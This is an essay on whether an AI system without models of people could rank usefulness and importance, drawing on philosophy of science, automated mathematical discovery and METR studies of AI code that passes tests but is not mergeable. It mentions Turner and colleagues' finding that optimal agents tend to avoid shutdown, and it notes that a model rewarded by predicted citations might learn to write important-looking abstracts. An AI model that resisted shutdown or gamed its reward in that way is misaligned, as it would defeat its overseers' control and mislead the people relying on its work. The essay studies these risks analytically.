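It matters even more whose options the system tries to increase. Turner and colleagues wrote their paper partly as a warning, because their theorems imply that optimal agents will often tend to avoid being shut down. A system that pursued its own POWER might be useful to nobody else. They also mention earlier experiments in which programs using the same formula for empowerment were helpful when they maximised a human player's empowerment and hostile when they minimised it.

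### What a full ranking needs

Let u(x) be how well a thing x serves a purpose u. There are two ways to compare things over a set of purposes without singling one out:

- **Partial ranking:** x is at least as useful as y if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every purpose u in the set.
- **Full ranking:** x is more useful than y if the weighted sum Σ w(u) u(x) is greater than Σ w(u) u(y), where w(u) is the weight of the purpose u.

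The partial ranking needs no weights, but it cannot rank x against y when x serves one purpose better and y serves another better. Some weights then favour x and others favour y. Suppose a foundry makes only castings that cost $100 or $400 to replace. The ring test saves $25 on each of the cheaper castings, and the dye test saves $25 on each of the dearer ones. The ring test is therefore more useful if more than half of the castings are the cheaper kind, and the dye test is if fewer than half are. Further study of the tests themselves would not settle which is more useful, because that depends on the mix of castings.

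One could avoid weighting purposes by judging each thing by the purpose it serves worst. Wolpert and Macready discuss a related possibility, where one search algorithm sometimes beats another by a wide margin and never loses by as much. But comparing margins across purposes requires a common scale, and the worst case depends on which purposes are included. If one of them requires a bridge to fail, a reliable bridge will rate very poorly.

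Purposes could instead be weighted without any information about human wishes, for instance by giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. This would still produce a full ranking. Wolpert considers a similar preference for simplicity in machine learning, and argues that it is an assumption about which problems are likely, not a way around the theorems. There is also no reason to expect simple purposes to be the ones people have. "Make everything as cold as possible" has a much shorter description than "keep the milk fresh without freezing the lettuce", but few people would want a refrigerator designed for it.

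So step 1 needs a qualification. Some comparisons of usefulness hold whatever anyone's purposes are, and a human-blind system could make them. It could recognise that one sensor's signal is a garbling of another's, or that one drill can do everything another can at no extra cost. It could also look for cheaper energy or stronger materials, which would help with a very wide range of goals. But to choose between the two, it would need weights. People could supply these as plain numbers, like the 60 percent in Walker's transit example.

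## Is an important result important only to someone?

If some truths matter more than others regardless of anyone's interests, a human-blind system could rank its own discoveries in science and mathematics without weights from people. Step 1 of the objection would then be false for importance, even if it is true for knives and bus networks.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher once saw no problem in saying that science aims at significant truths. He changed his mind in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). He still holds that science discovers truths about a real world, but he argues that the significance of those truths depends on the interests and history of the people looking for them.

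### The ideal atlas

Kitcher compares science to map-making. He sees no good reason to believe in an ideal atlas that cartographers are working towards, a set of maps that would serve any purpose. Brown (2010) illustrates the point in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* with three maps. A topographic map gives a lot of detail about elevation but is a poor guide to a city. An electoral map leaves out the roads and rivers. A subway map distorts distances, which is part of what makes it easy to use. Only the territory itself contains enough information for every purpose.

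The map analogy has a weakness. Maps leave things out partly because paper is small and people can take in only so much, whereas a machine could store the hills, the votes and the train lines together. But the machine would still have no way of determining which of its billions of truths deserved attention, which is the problem Kitcher is trying to solve.

### Inherited significance

Much research is significant only because of other research. Kitcher represents this with a *significance graph*, in which arrows connect questions, claims, techniques and equipment. An arrow from one item to another means that the second inherits significance from the first.

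In *Regarding scientific significance*, Magnus (2008) draws a small graph for syphilis. It starts with the question of how to maintain human health, which gives significance to the questions of what causes syphilis and how to treat it. Those questions once gave significance to the question of how cases vary with climate and season, because the pattern might have offered a clue. When researchers discovered the bacillus, the arrows to the climate question disappeared, and the climate data stopped being significant even though they were still true.

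This required a change in medical knowledge, but not in anyone's wishes. Magnus points out that experts draw the arrows, using the best science available. A human-blind system might be very good at drawing them. Given the question about health, it could work out that the bacillus now deserved more study than the weather. But somebody would still have to supply the aim, as with von Wright's carving knife.

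The questions at the start of a graph don't inherit their significance, so it must come from somewhere else. One source is practical aims. Magnus mentions research on nuclear warheads, which is significant only because of military or commercial objectives. But if practical aims were the only source, science would be no more than a way of controlling nature. Kitcher avoids this conclusion by appealing to *natural curiosity*. In Magnus's example, a child looking up in awe at a fossil Tyrannosaurus isn't thinking about how fossils help geologists find minerals. Kitcher thinks some questions are significant simply because creatures like us find them interesting.

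Brown thinks curiosity is too weak to support so much. Kitcher rejects several traditional aims of science, such as finding the laws of nature or unifying the sciences, by asking why achieving them would be so valuable. But one can ask the same about knowing what dinosaurs were like. Curiosity also varies from one scientist to another. The Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist Salvador Luria admitted that he lacked enthusiasm for the "big problems" of the universe.

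Brown proposes instead that research is significant if it addresses a genuine problem, meaning one that disrupts something people are doing. Its significance depends on how much the activity matters and how badly the problem disrupts it. Even a slight doubt about the side effects of vaccines would be significant, because vaccination matters so much to medicine. Brown's account doesn't rely on curiosity, but it still requires people to care about the activity. Brown and Kitcher disagree about which facts about people make research significant, but on both accounts a system would need some such facts to rank results.

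A significance graph also contains no quantities, so it can show that two projects are both significant but not which should get more money. To settle that, Kitcher imagines citizens who learn about one another's preferences, hear from experts what research is possible, and then vote. Their votes would serve the same purpose as the weights in a full ranking of tools.

### Truths that lead to further truths

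Scientists often explain importance without mentioning what people want. In a review of Kitcher's book for American Scientist (2002), the physicist David Goodstein recalls discussing with Richard Feynman why some scientists kept making important discoveries while others with equal technical skill did not. Feynman decided that the productive ones chose important problems, by which he meant problems whose solutions also shed unexpected light on other problems. It seems a machine could check this by counting how many other problems each result helped to solve.

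Magnus explains why defining a truth's importance by the further truths it leads to starts a regress. A truth isn't important just because it makes trivia easier to catalogue. The further truths must be important too, and then we need to know what makes *them* important. A formula for the distance between any two grains of sand on a beach would solve an enormous number of problems, but Feynman would hardly have thought it a great discovery.

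It is hard to stop the regress by saying that only the number of further truths matters, because truths are hard to count. Magnus notes that most inquiries could lead to infinitely many. Someone who learns that there are 53 specks of dust on a desk can deduce that there are fewer than 54, fewer than 55, and so on forever. Kitcher finds the same difficulty with counting the explanations a truth plays a part in, since every truth plays a part in infinitely many.

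If one person knows everything that another knows and more, the first person's knowledge is still better, or at least more extensive. Magnus accepts this, but points out that few scientific theories contain all the claims of a rival, and that the comparison doesn't show how much the extra knowledge is worth. Like the partial rankings of tools and tests, this comparison leaves most pairs unranked.

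### How much truth is in a sentence?

Many philosophers have concluded from the fact that some truths are trivial that inquiry must aim at something besides truth. In *Epistemic Goals and Epistemic Values*, Grimm (2008) thinks it would be ridiculous to say that someone who declines to spend an evening memorising the phone book for Topeka, Kansas, has missed a chance to enrich their mind. Lack of time doesn't explain this, because counting specks of dust would be no more worthwhile for someone who lived for ever.

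Treanor (2012), in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry*, thinks the usual argument is a bad one. It asks us to choose between learning two truths:

- Grain of sand x is so many millimetres from grain of sand y.
- Stars form when massive clouds of molecular hydrogen collapse due to gravity.

Nearly everyone would choose the sentence about the stars. The argument is that each sentence states one truth, so we must be choosing based on something other than the number of truths, such as what interests or matters to us.

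Treanor replies that nobody has shown that the two sentences contain the same *amount* of truth. Suppose Affan has a daughter and a son. Someone who would rather learn this than only that he has a daughter is simply choosing more truth. The word "and" makes the difference obvious, but grammar can also hide it. Treanor borrows an example from Bertrand Russell, who said that "Socrates is dead" combines two statements, that Socrates was alive and that he is not alive now. The sentence about stars likewise combines the truths that stars form, that they form from clouds, that the clouds are molecular hydrogen and that the clouds collapse. The sentence about sand also contains several truths, perhaps five.

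Counting sentences is therefore a poor way to measure truth. Treanor compares it to measuring whisky by passing the bottle around and counting the swigs, except that swigs vary much less in size than sentences do.

If Treanor is right, people might prefer the sentence about stars because it contains more truth, and their preference need not involve human interests. The preference is then not the easy evidence for Kitcher that it seemed to be. But this doesn't show that the sentence does contain more truth, which would require a way of measuring truth.

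Treanor's later paper, *Truth and Epistemic Value*, compares the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* with a 37-sentence tourist pamphlet about Dirleton Castle in Scotland. The encyclopaedia obviously contains more truth, but Treanor says at the start that the paper will not explain what containing more truth is, only what it is not. It can't be a matter of having more sentences, since a printer could publish the whole encyclopaedia as one long sentence. Counting the smallest possible truths instead would require a perfect language that probably doesn't exist.

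Even with such a language, counting would fail. The pamphlet leaves out more truth than the encyclopaedia, but each leaves out infinitely many truths, presumably the same number. Treanor also considers measuring a body of truth by what it enables people to do, but finds abilities just as hard to count.

Information theory offers a purpose-free measure that Treanor doesn't discuss in these papers, the number of bits, but it gives absurd results as a measure of importance. If every ten-digit number is equally likely, a stranger's phone number carries log₂(10¹⁰), or about 33 bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 1 bit on average, even if the question is whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions, which mathematicians spent decades trying to settle.

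### Nature's joints

Perhaps the missing measure should depend on which properties a truth is about. Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem leaves open whether some properties really count for more than others. David Lewis, in "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), argues that some do. He calls a small minority of properties, likely including mass and charge, perfectly natural, and holds that things that share them really resemble one another. Philosophers say such properties carve nature at its joints, a phrase that goes back to Plato.

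Theodore Sider, in *Writing the Book of the World* (2011), imagines a universe full of fluid, red on one side of a boundary and blue on the other. Its inhabitants ignore the boundary, draw a diagonal across it, and invent words for the two sides of their line. They can describe their universe without saying anything false, but Sider thinks they would still be making a mistake, however well their words suited them, because belief aims at the right divisions as well as at truth.

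Natural properties probably provide the strongest case for importance that doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and a system that knew a lot of physics might be good at finding them. To rank results by importance on this basis, the system would need a list of the natural properties, a scale for less natural ones such as being a bacterium, and a rule for deriving a result's importance from the naturalness of its terms.

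The rule for ranking results matters a great deal. Distance is a good candidate for a natural property, so a statement of the distance between two electrons describes nature in nearly fundamental terms. The discovery that a bacterium causes syphilis involves properties that don't appear in fundamental physics. A machine that ranked results only by their terms would put the statement about electrons above the discovery about syphilis.

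Lewis's theory of laws suggests a better rule. On his account, the laws of nature belong to whichever true system best combines simplicity with strength, which is how much information it gives about the world. He requires the systems to be stated in terms of natural properties, because otherwise one could make any theory look simple by inventing a single word for its entire content. A result could then be important to the extent that it helps to build the best system, and the result about the two electrons would rank near the bottom.

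But someone would have to decide how much strength to give up for simplicity. Lewis hoped that one system would win by a wide margin under any reasonable trade-off between the two. If so, a machine might not need a person to choose the trade-off. It could then rank contributions to fundamental theory without reference to human purposes, though finding the cause of syphilis would probably rank low.

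The philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout say, in a passage that Magnus quotes, that discovering the truth about the world's physical or social structure is intrinsically valuable. On this view, physicists had a reason to look for the Higgs boson even if finding it never had practical results. Magnus objects that they give no argument for this intrinsic value. Their view would also need a definition of "structure" that excluded the arrangement of dust on a desk. A machine choosing between two discoveries would then need a scale of intrinsic value, because knowing that both are valuable doesn't show which to pursue.

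### Following explanations down

In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), the physicist Steven Weinberg recommends asking "why?" repeatedly. Someone who asks why chalk is white will learn which light it absorbs, then how its atoms and molecules behave, then about quantum mechanics and the particles that make up atoms. Weinberg imagines arrows connecting each principle to the ones that explain it. He says the arrows seem to lead towards the same few fundamental laws wherever one starts. He used this argument to support the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that the US Congress cancelled in 1993.

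An important strength of Weinberg's argument is that the arrows didn't have to converge. Biology might have had its own basic laws, unconnected to those of physics. If the arrows do converge, that is a discovery about the world and doesn't depend on what anybody wants.

To rank results by the arrows, a machine would need a definition of explanation that it could apply to any pair of results. Kitcher doubts that one definition would fit every science. Brown reports Kitcher's example of trends in the numbers of boys and girls born. A full account of the chemistry behind these births wouldn't help anyone understand the trend, but an explanation in terms of natural selection would. Weinberg could reply that natural selection itself results from physical laws and historical accidents, so it adds a step to the chain of explanation but doesn't change the direction of the arrows.

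The machine would also need a reason to treat the most fundamental results as the most important. If closeness to the fundamental laws were all that mattered, a minor result in particle physics would be more important than the structure of DNA, and few scientists would agree. Mathematics makes the gap even clearer. If we treat proofs as explanations, all the arrows in a subject lead back to its axioms. One axiom of set theory says that two sets with the same members are the same set. It is about as fundamental as mathematics gets, but nobody would call it the most important discovery in the subject. (Programs can also compute simpler scores of how interesting a theorem is, with mixed success.)

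### The 2026 dispute in mathematics

In 2026, many leading mathematicians described the goal of mathematics in terms that seem to involve people. Yet mathematics might appear to be the best place to look for importance that doesn't depend on people, since its truths don't depend on them in any obvious way.

On 11 September, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They were reacting to rapid progress in AI. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics, as Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. OpenAI had begun training a new internal model on 28 August. By 21 September, it had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory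 Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

It argues that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding and insight. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The signatories fear that AI companies will mass-produce "true/false" statements faster than anyone can learn from them, which could destroy the conditions that new ideas need to develop.

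If understanding is the goal, a theorem is important because of what it does for whoever understands it, and that depends on what they already know. The declaration is clearly about human understanding, since it warns of losing the "human transmission chain" between mathematicians. But one could agree that understanding is the goal and accept that machines could do it. Importance would then still refer to the state of some mind, though not necessarily a human one.

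Someone who believes in objective importance can reasonably reply that people come to appreciate an important theorem by understanding it, but that its importance is what made it worth understanding. The declaration describes famous problems as landmarks in a mathematical landscape, and a landscape can have features worth seeing even if no one has visited it. The declaration doesn't rule out this view. But anyone who wants a machine to rank theorems would still have to say what makes one theorem more important than another, and the proposals of Lewis and Weinberg don't yet do this for mathematics.

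Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, published on Tao's blog, argues that understanding can't be separated from usefulness either. Cohn says that people can't just ask mathematicians for the answers they need and skip the explanations, because people who lack crucial understanding can't figure out what they need to know. If so, this is also a problem for human-blind systems, because giving them good questions may require much of the understanding that people hoped to do without.

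In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but calls understanding relative and in some sense a luxury. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen adds that mathematics may also have value in discovering what is true, whether or not we can understand it. That comes close to the view that importance doesn't depend on people, but Nguyen then welcomes AI's ability to produce truths "that we find useful", which again ties their value to people.

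M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But universities and journals have long rewarded people for producing papers, and Doğan finds it strange to blame machines for becoming extremely efficient at it.

OpenAI's published position is closer to the declaration than one might expect. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, which OpenAI posted on 6 October, says the company wants its results to "push the frontier of human knowledge" and promises to fund workshops and conferences on understanding major results produced by AI. The post doesn't mention the declaration. Ten days later, Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) also reported a donation. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the company's latest manuscripts as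 "a form of raw research data". OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as shepherds, organising groups of people to turn the data into scientific understanding, provided enough people can be found to keep up.

OpenAI and the medallists both distinguish a correct proof from the understanding people may get from it. They differ mainly over whether racing to solve famous problems helps or harms that understanding. OpenAI's model solved long-standing problems that mathematicians had already singled out as worth solving, so its record doesn't settle whether a machine could recognise importance without people.

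## Have programs managed to judge what is interesting without human data?

Programs have been choosing which mathematics to pursue since 1976, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote AM. It started with 115 elementary concepts, such as sets, and looked for new concepts and conjectures. It found prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If AM found these by its own standard of interest, that would be good evidence that a machine can recognise worthwhile mathematics without people.

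### How AM scored a concept

AM kept a list of up to 4,000 possible tasks, such as finding examples of a concept, and worked on the one with the highest score. Colton, Bundy and Walsh (2000) explain in *On The Notion Of Interestingness In Automated Mathematical Discovery* that Lenat had written 242 rules of thumb, and that a rule that proposed a task also supplied numerical reasons for doing it. AM combined these reasons into a score with a formula that gave most weight to the reasons for finding the concept interesting. One rule rated a concept as more interesting if AM had derived it in more than one way, and another rated it as dull if several attempts had turned up few examples.

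Of AM's 43 rules for scoring concepts, 33 worked only if something else, such as a closely related concept, was already interesting. They passed that interest on, much as significance passes along the arrows of Kitcher's graphs. A lot of the original interest came from the user, who could interrupt AM and mark a concept as interesting by naming it. Because AM could invent only about 170 concepts, the user's choices had a large effect. If Lenat showed an interest in division, AM was much more likely to go on to count divisors and find the primes. Lenat acknowledged that AM's best examples were brought to full fruition "only by a human developer".

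Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, describes how AM arrived at numbers. AM already had a test for whether two lists were the same size. It replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, T, so that any list of three things became three Ts. Lenat named these collections of Ts "Numbers", and AM went on to define addition and multiplication for them. In Haase's view, AM had produced only tokens, and it was Lenat who connected them with the idea of lists of equal size.

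Lenat's choice of programming language also helped. AM stored its concepts as short pieces of LISP code and invented new ones by altering that code. Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, concludes that this worked only because LISP is deeply related to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one useful concept often produced another. When Lenat made the same kinds of change to the rules of thumb, the new rules were almost always useless. Lenat and Brown (1984), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, argue that the representation of concepts was crucial to AM's discoveries, and ask where the meaning of those discoveries "really resides".

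Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found the techniques of the program AM somewhat obscure despite its impressive performance. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because researchers had not done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures.

AM's dependence on LISP doesn't rule out systems that judge what is interesting without human data, since a programming language is not a model of people. Designers could perhaps give such a system a language in which many short expressions are worth studying. But they would be building their own mathematical taste into the language, and would need that taste to check whether the language worked.

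### Five programs and six measures

Colton and colleagues compare AM with four later programs and identify six kinds of measure: whether the known examples support a conjecture, how new it is, how surprising it is, how many objects it applies to, how complex it is, and whether it helps with a task the user has set. A program can compute the first five without asking anyone what they want, though in practice people contributed in other ways.

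| Program | Examples of what it favoured | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AM | Concepts with high scores under its rules | The rules, the first concepts and names for interesting ones |
| GT (graph theory) | Properties with enough examples | A few first concepts and, if they wished, a focus |
| Graffiti (mainly graph theory) | Inequalities that improve on all earlier ones for at least one graph | Well-known quantities to compare, and a check for trivial results |
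| System by Bagai and colleagues (plane geometry) | Diagrams that nobody can draw | Almost nothing after the design of the program |
| HR (algebra, graphs and numbers) | Concepts with a high weighted score for novelty, simplicity and similar qualities | The weights, or a classification to reproduce |

When Colton and colleagues wrote, only Graffiti and HR had added to mathematics. More than 60 papers had investigated Graffiti's conjectures. HR had found 14 interesting number sequences missing from the standard encyclopedia, and theorems about them. One theorem is that if a number's divisors add up to a prime, then the number of divisors is also prime. For example, the divisors of 16 add up to 31, and there are 5 of them. The geometry system, which came closest to working without human guidance, rediscovered known results. Five programs are too few to prove much, but the pattern is not encouraging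 for anyone who hopes to remove people from the process.

Even when a measure makes no reference to human purposes, somebody also has to decide whether a high value is good or bad. For example, 2 is the only even prime. One program might rate the concept "even prime" as interesting because it leads to the conjecture that there are no others, while another program using the same measure might rate it as dull because it has only one example.

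### How much work a lemma saves

A lemma is a result that mathematicians prove mainly to help prove others. One could define its value as how much it shortens other proofs. This is probably the most promising measure of mathematical importance that doesn't refer to human purposes. It resembles Feynman's idea that important problems shed light on other problems, but a machine can calculate it.

Suppose that a lemma takes *p* lines to prove, *k* theorems depend on it, and citing it takes *r* lines. Without the lemma, all *k* proofs have to include those *p* lines. With it, the collection contains the *p* lines once, plus *k* citations. The saving is:

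*V = kp − (p + kr)*

If a lemma's proof takes 30 lines, a citation takes one line and five theorems need the lemma, stating it separately saves 150 − 35 = 115 lines. If only one theorem needs it, stating it separately adds a line. The formula also filters out some trivial results, because a lemma with a one-line proof never saves any lines, however often people cite it.

Euclid proved that a prime that divides a product must divide at least one of the factors, and that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. Suppose the first proof takes 30 lines, the second takes 10, and citing either result takes one.

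| Collection | Theorems using the result about primes | Lines saved | Theorems using the result about angles | Lines saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general textbook | 5 | 115 | 4 | 26 |
| A geometry textbook | 1 | −1 | 12 | 98 |
| The general textbook with ten extra theorems | 5 | 115 | 14 | 116 |

The result about primes would rank higher for the general textbook than for the geometry textbook, and each ranking is correct for its own book. The third row is more worrying because adding ten theorems is enough to reverse the general textbook's ranking. These could be statements such as "if two angles of a triangle are 50 and 60 degrees, the third is 70 degrees", and a program could add a million more true ones in an afternoon.

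Counting only theorems that are worth having would require the judgment that the measure was supposed to replace. Weighting each theorem by its usefulness in proving others would bring back the regress that Magnus describes. If the measure instead counted every provable statement below a certain length, no editor would have to choose the theorems, but nearly all of them would be as dull as the ones about particular triangles, and the measure would rate most highly the lemmas that shortened dull proofs.

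People choose what goes into real collections of mathematics. *Mathematical Knowledge Bases as Grammar-Compressed Proof Terms* (2025) applies compression to the proofs in Metamath, a large library of machine-checked mathematics, and discusses how the results might guide programs that search for proofs. Such a program would favour lemmas that suit the theorems people have put into Metamath.

People seem to organise proofs in a way that saves repetition. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) estimates how much of the possible compression different collections achieve. Mathlib, the main library for the proof-checking language Lean, achieves 73%, and research code by human authors achieves 61%. A collection of AI-written proofs about sphere packing achieves the least of those compared. AI-written proofs also contain two to four times as much possible compression as Mathlib's. Much of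 this difference comes from proof length, since the factor is only about 1.6 when longer AI-written proofs are compared with Mathlib proofs of equal size. The measure captures only repetition, so a lemma that clarifies a proof without removing repeated steps would get no credit.

### Looking for compressible mathematics

A machine could avoid choosing a collection by looking for areas of mathematics that are easy to compress. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compression is all you need* that compressibility distinguishes human mathematics from the set of all formal deductions. People define concepts in terms of other concepts, which makes statements and proofs much shorter. Ordinary numerals shorten numbers in the same way, since a million takes a million strokes to write as a tally but only seven digits.

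Aksenov and colleagues illustrate the difference with two ways of combining symbols. Ten As and Bs can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different strings if order matters, but only 11 different collections if it doesn't. Most long strings have no short description, whereas "500 As and 300 Bs" describes a collection of 800 letters. They argue that human mathematics compresses more like the unordered collections, even though changing the order of symbols in a formal proof can ruin it, and they test their model against Mathlib.

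Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, suggest that AI agents exploring mathematics should look for compressible developments, which they consider the most likely to be "fruitful and explicable". A system without human data could follow this advice, because it would only have to check how much its own definitions shortened its statements and proofs.

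If the proposal is right, it could keep such a system from searching through endless formulas that nobody could understand. But dull mathematics can be highly compressible too. The million theorems about particular triangles are easy to compress because they all follow from one short rule, but listing them would be pointless. Because people chose Mathlib's contents, it can show at most that the mathematics people like is compressible. For compressibility to guide the system, people would also have to like most compressible mathematics, and Mathlib can't provide evidence about that.

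Aksenov and colleagues describe human mathematics as the arguments that people find, or would appreciate if an AI system found them. People may appreciate compressible mathematics partly because their memories are small and their lives are short. Compressibility would then be a good proxy for human interest, but not a standard that every possible mathematician would share.

### Comparing the measures with mathematicians' choices

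*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tests several measures against the theorems that mathematicians have singled out in Mathlib. Contributors listed 3,205 theorems as main results of the files that contain them. Some theorems also appear in curated lists, such as a well-known list of 100 theorems, and 1,684 have names in their documentation. The table shows how often each measure ranks a singled-out theorem above another theorem from the same subfield that wasn't singled out. Guessing would score 50%.

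| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in later proofs | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |
| Length of the proof relative to the statement | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Height of the chain of results below the theorem | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All features available when someone proves it | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| A language model's rating of the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
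| All those features and the rating combined | 81.3% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

Use in later proofs, which is the closest of these to the value of a lemma, does worst. Adding it to the features available at the start makes no detectable difference, so mathematicians evidently don't single out theorems mainly for the work they save. For definitions, however, later use reaches 67.7%, compared with 60.9% for the features available at the start and 54.9% for the language model.

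The height of the chain of results is more encouraging for systems that use no human data. A program can compute it without information about which theorems people admire, and it matches their choices in more than 70% of comparisons. The combined features score higher, but those scores depend on human judgments because Gangloff used the mathematicians' selections to set each feature's weight.

These weights seem to generalize. A single set retains 91 to 99% of the predictive signal for each of the three kinds of selection. Weights that Gangloff fitted to five features in Mathlib also predict which Metamath theorems are on the list of 100, with a score of 76.9%, compared with 77.8% for weights fitted to Metamath itself. People might therefore be able to give a system much of their taste in theorems as a short list of numbers, like the 60 percent in Walker's transit plan. Fifteen weights would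 presumably also be much less useful for manipulating people than a detailed psychological model.

But every theorem in the test was already in Mathlib, so someone had thought it worth including. A system exploring by itself would also have to reject huge numbers of results that nobody would include. Gangloff made a harder test by having a language model write dull variants of 1,467 singled-out results, for example by weakening them or covering only a special case. Some features made this test unfairly easy, because the text before a theorem in a file often leads up to it. Without those features, the program picked the original in 33% of cases, compared with 21% for guessing. This small advantage didn't carry over to kinds of variant the program hadn't been trained on.

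A language model's success at judging what is interesting is weak evidence about systems without human data, since the model has learned from human writing. Gangloff's language model did better than the features on curated lists when it could also see the proofs, and Gangloff attributes this to its knowledge of which results people teach and survey. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra et al., 2025) compares people's and language models' judgments of how interesting mathematical problems are. Close agreement would show that a model had learned human standards well, but not that it could have reached them independently.

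### Learning a standard from exploration

Tsoukalas and colleagues (2025) come closer to doing without human judgments in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*. They built FERMAT, an environment in which programs can invent definitions as well as problems, and EvoAbstract, a method that uses a language model to devise measures of how interesting a concept is. In elementary number theory and finite fields, the learned measures helped discover concepts significantly better than hand-written ones did. Gangloff points out that the learned measures came from the system's own exploration, not from a record of mathematicians' choices.

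This is an advance on AM, whose rules Lenat had to write one by one. It shows that a program can improve its standard for what is interesting during a search, at least when it has a way to measure success. But the language model that devised the measures had learned from human writing, which includes a lot of number theory. In a convincing test of human-blind systems, the program would start without such a model, explore an unfamiliar area, and only afterwards show its results to mathematicians.

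### Citations and experiments

Other researchers rely on human judgments. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, treat citations as the scientific community's judgment of a paper. They give a model the titles and abstracts of two papers and train it to predict which has more citations relative to its peers. They then use this model, called Scientific Judge, to reward a second model, Scientific Thinker, for proposing ideas likely to have high impact.

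Scientific Judge represents what scientists approve of, so it is a human model in the sense used here. The better it works, the stronger the evidence that AI can learn scientific taste from people, which is not what the designers of a human-blind system need to know. They could use such a judge to choose their system's problems, but Kumar and Garrabrant wanted only people, or systems without human models, to do that job. The arrangement would bring back the kind of system they hoped to avoid. (Scientific Thinker might also learn to write abstracts that look important, since its reward is a prediction of citations and not a finished piece of research.)

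Choosing a good experiment is a different skill from choosing a good question. *TastyBench* (2025), a project to measure research taste in language models, calls the first skill tactical taste and compares it to choosing how to climb a mountain. Tactical taste includes designing experiments that distinguish between hypotheses and interpreting ambiguous results. A researcher who is good at this learns more from the same amount of computing.

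A system trained without human data might become very good at choosing experiments if somebody gave it an objective. Whether an experiment advances a fixed objective is a fact about the world, so the system could learn to predict it by running experiments and checking the results. It wouldn't need to know why anyone had chosen the objective, so it could pursue one that nobody cared about just as efficiently.

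## How often does work that meets its specification turn out not to be useful?

Software projects are a good place to measure what specifications leave out, because many of them check each proposed change twice. Automated tests, which serve as a specification, check that the change does what it is supposed to do. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, then decides whether the project would be better off with the change merged into its official code.

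### Changes that pass the tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares whether an AI model's code passes tests with whether it is ready to merge. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025. The people who originally did these tasks had also written tests, which the model couldn't see. On average, the model's changes passed all of a task's tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers read 15 of the changes and judged that none was ready to merge.

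Four of those 15 had passed every test. One of the four still didn't work properly, three had poor documentation, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make such a change ready to merge, whereas the tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. So a change that nobody would merge as it stood could still save a maintainer time, and could therefore be useful without being good, in von Wright's terms.

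Four changes are too few to establish a rate, and the judges were METR's own researchers, not the maintainers. METR (2026) improved on both points by having four maintainers from three projects review 296 changes by five AI models, all but 31 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a machine had written each change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

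The 68% acceptance rate means the maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted. Some of the apparent gap between meeting a specification and being useful therefore comes from people disagreeing with each other, or from the same people judging differently on different days. Even if a system perfectly predicted one maintainer's decisions, another maintainer would still reject some of its changes.

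The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. More thorough tests could have caught those faults without reference to what reviewers like. The maintainers rejected other changes that worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Tests of what a program does can't detect those faults, because they concern how hard the code will be for people to read and modify.

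The models had only one attempt at each change, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rate may be quite different for models in late 2026. The rate also depends on the work. In this study, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, and the human solutions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. These differences probably explain much of why half of the changes were acceptable in this study and none of the four were in the earlier one.

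### Writing down what maintainers want

If tests leave out what maintainers care about, maintainers could write it down. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built this way by Cognition, a company that sells an AI coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. For each task, they listed the criteria a change must meet before they would merge it, and other criteria for quality.

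Programs check many of the criteria. For example, they run the model's own tests on the old, faulty code to confirm that they fail, since a test that passes there can't be detecting the fault. A language model checks qualities such as readability.

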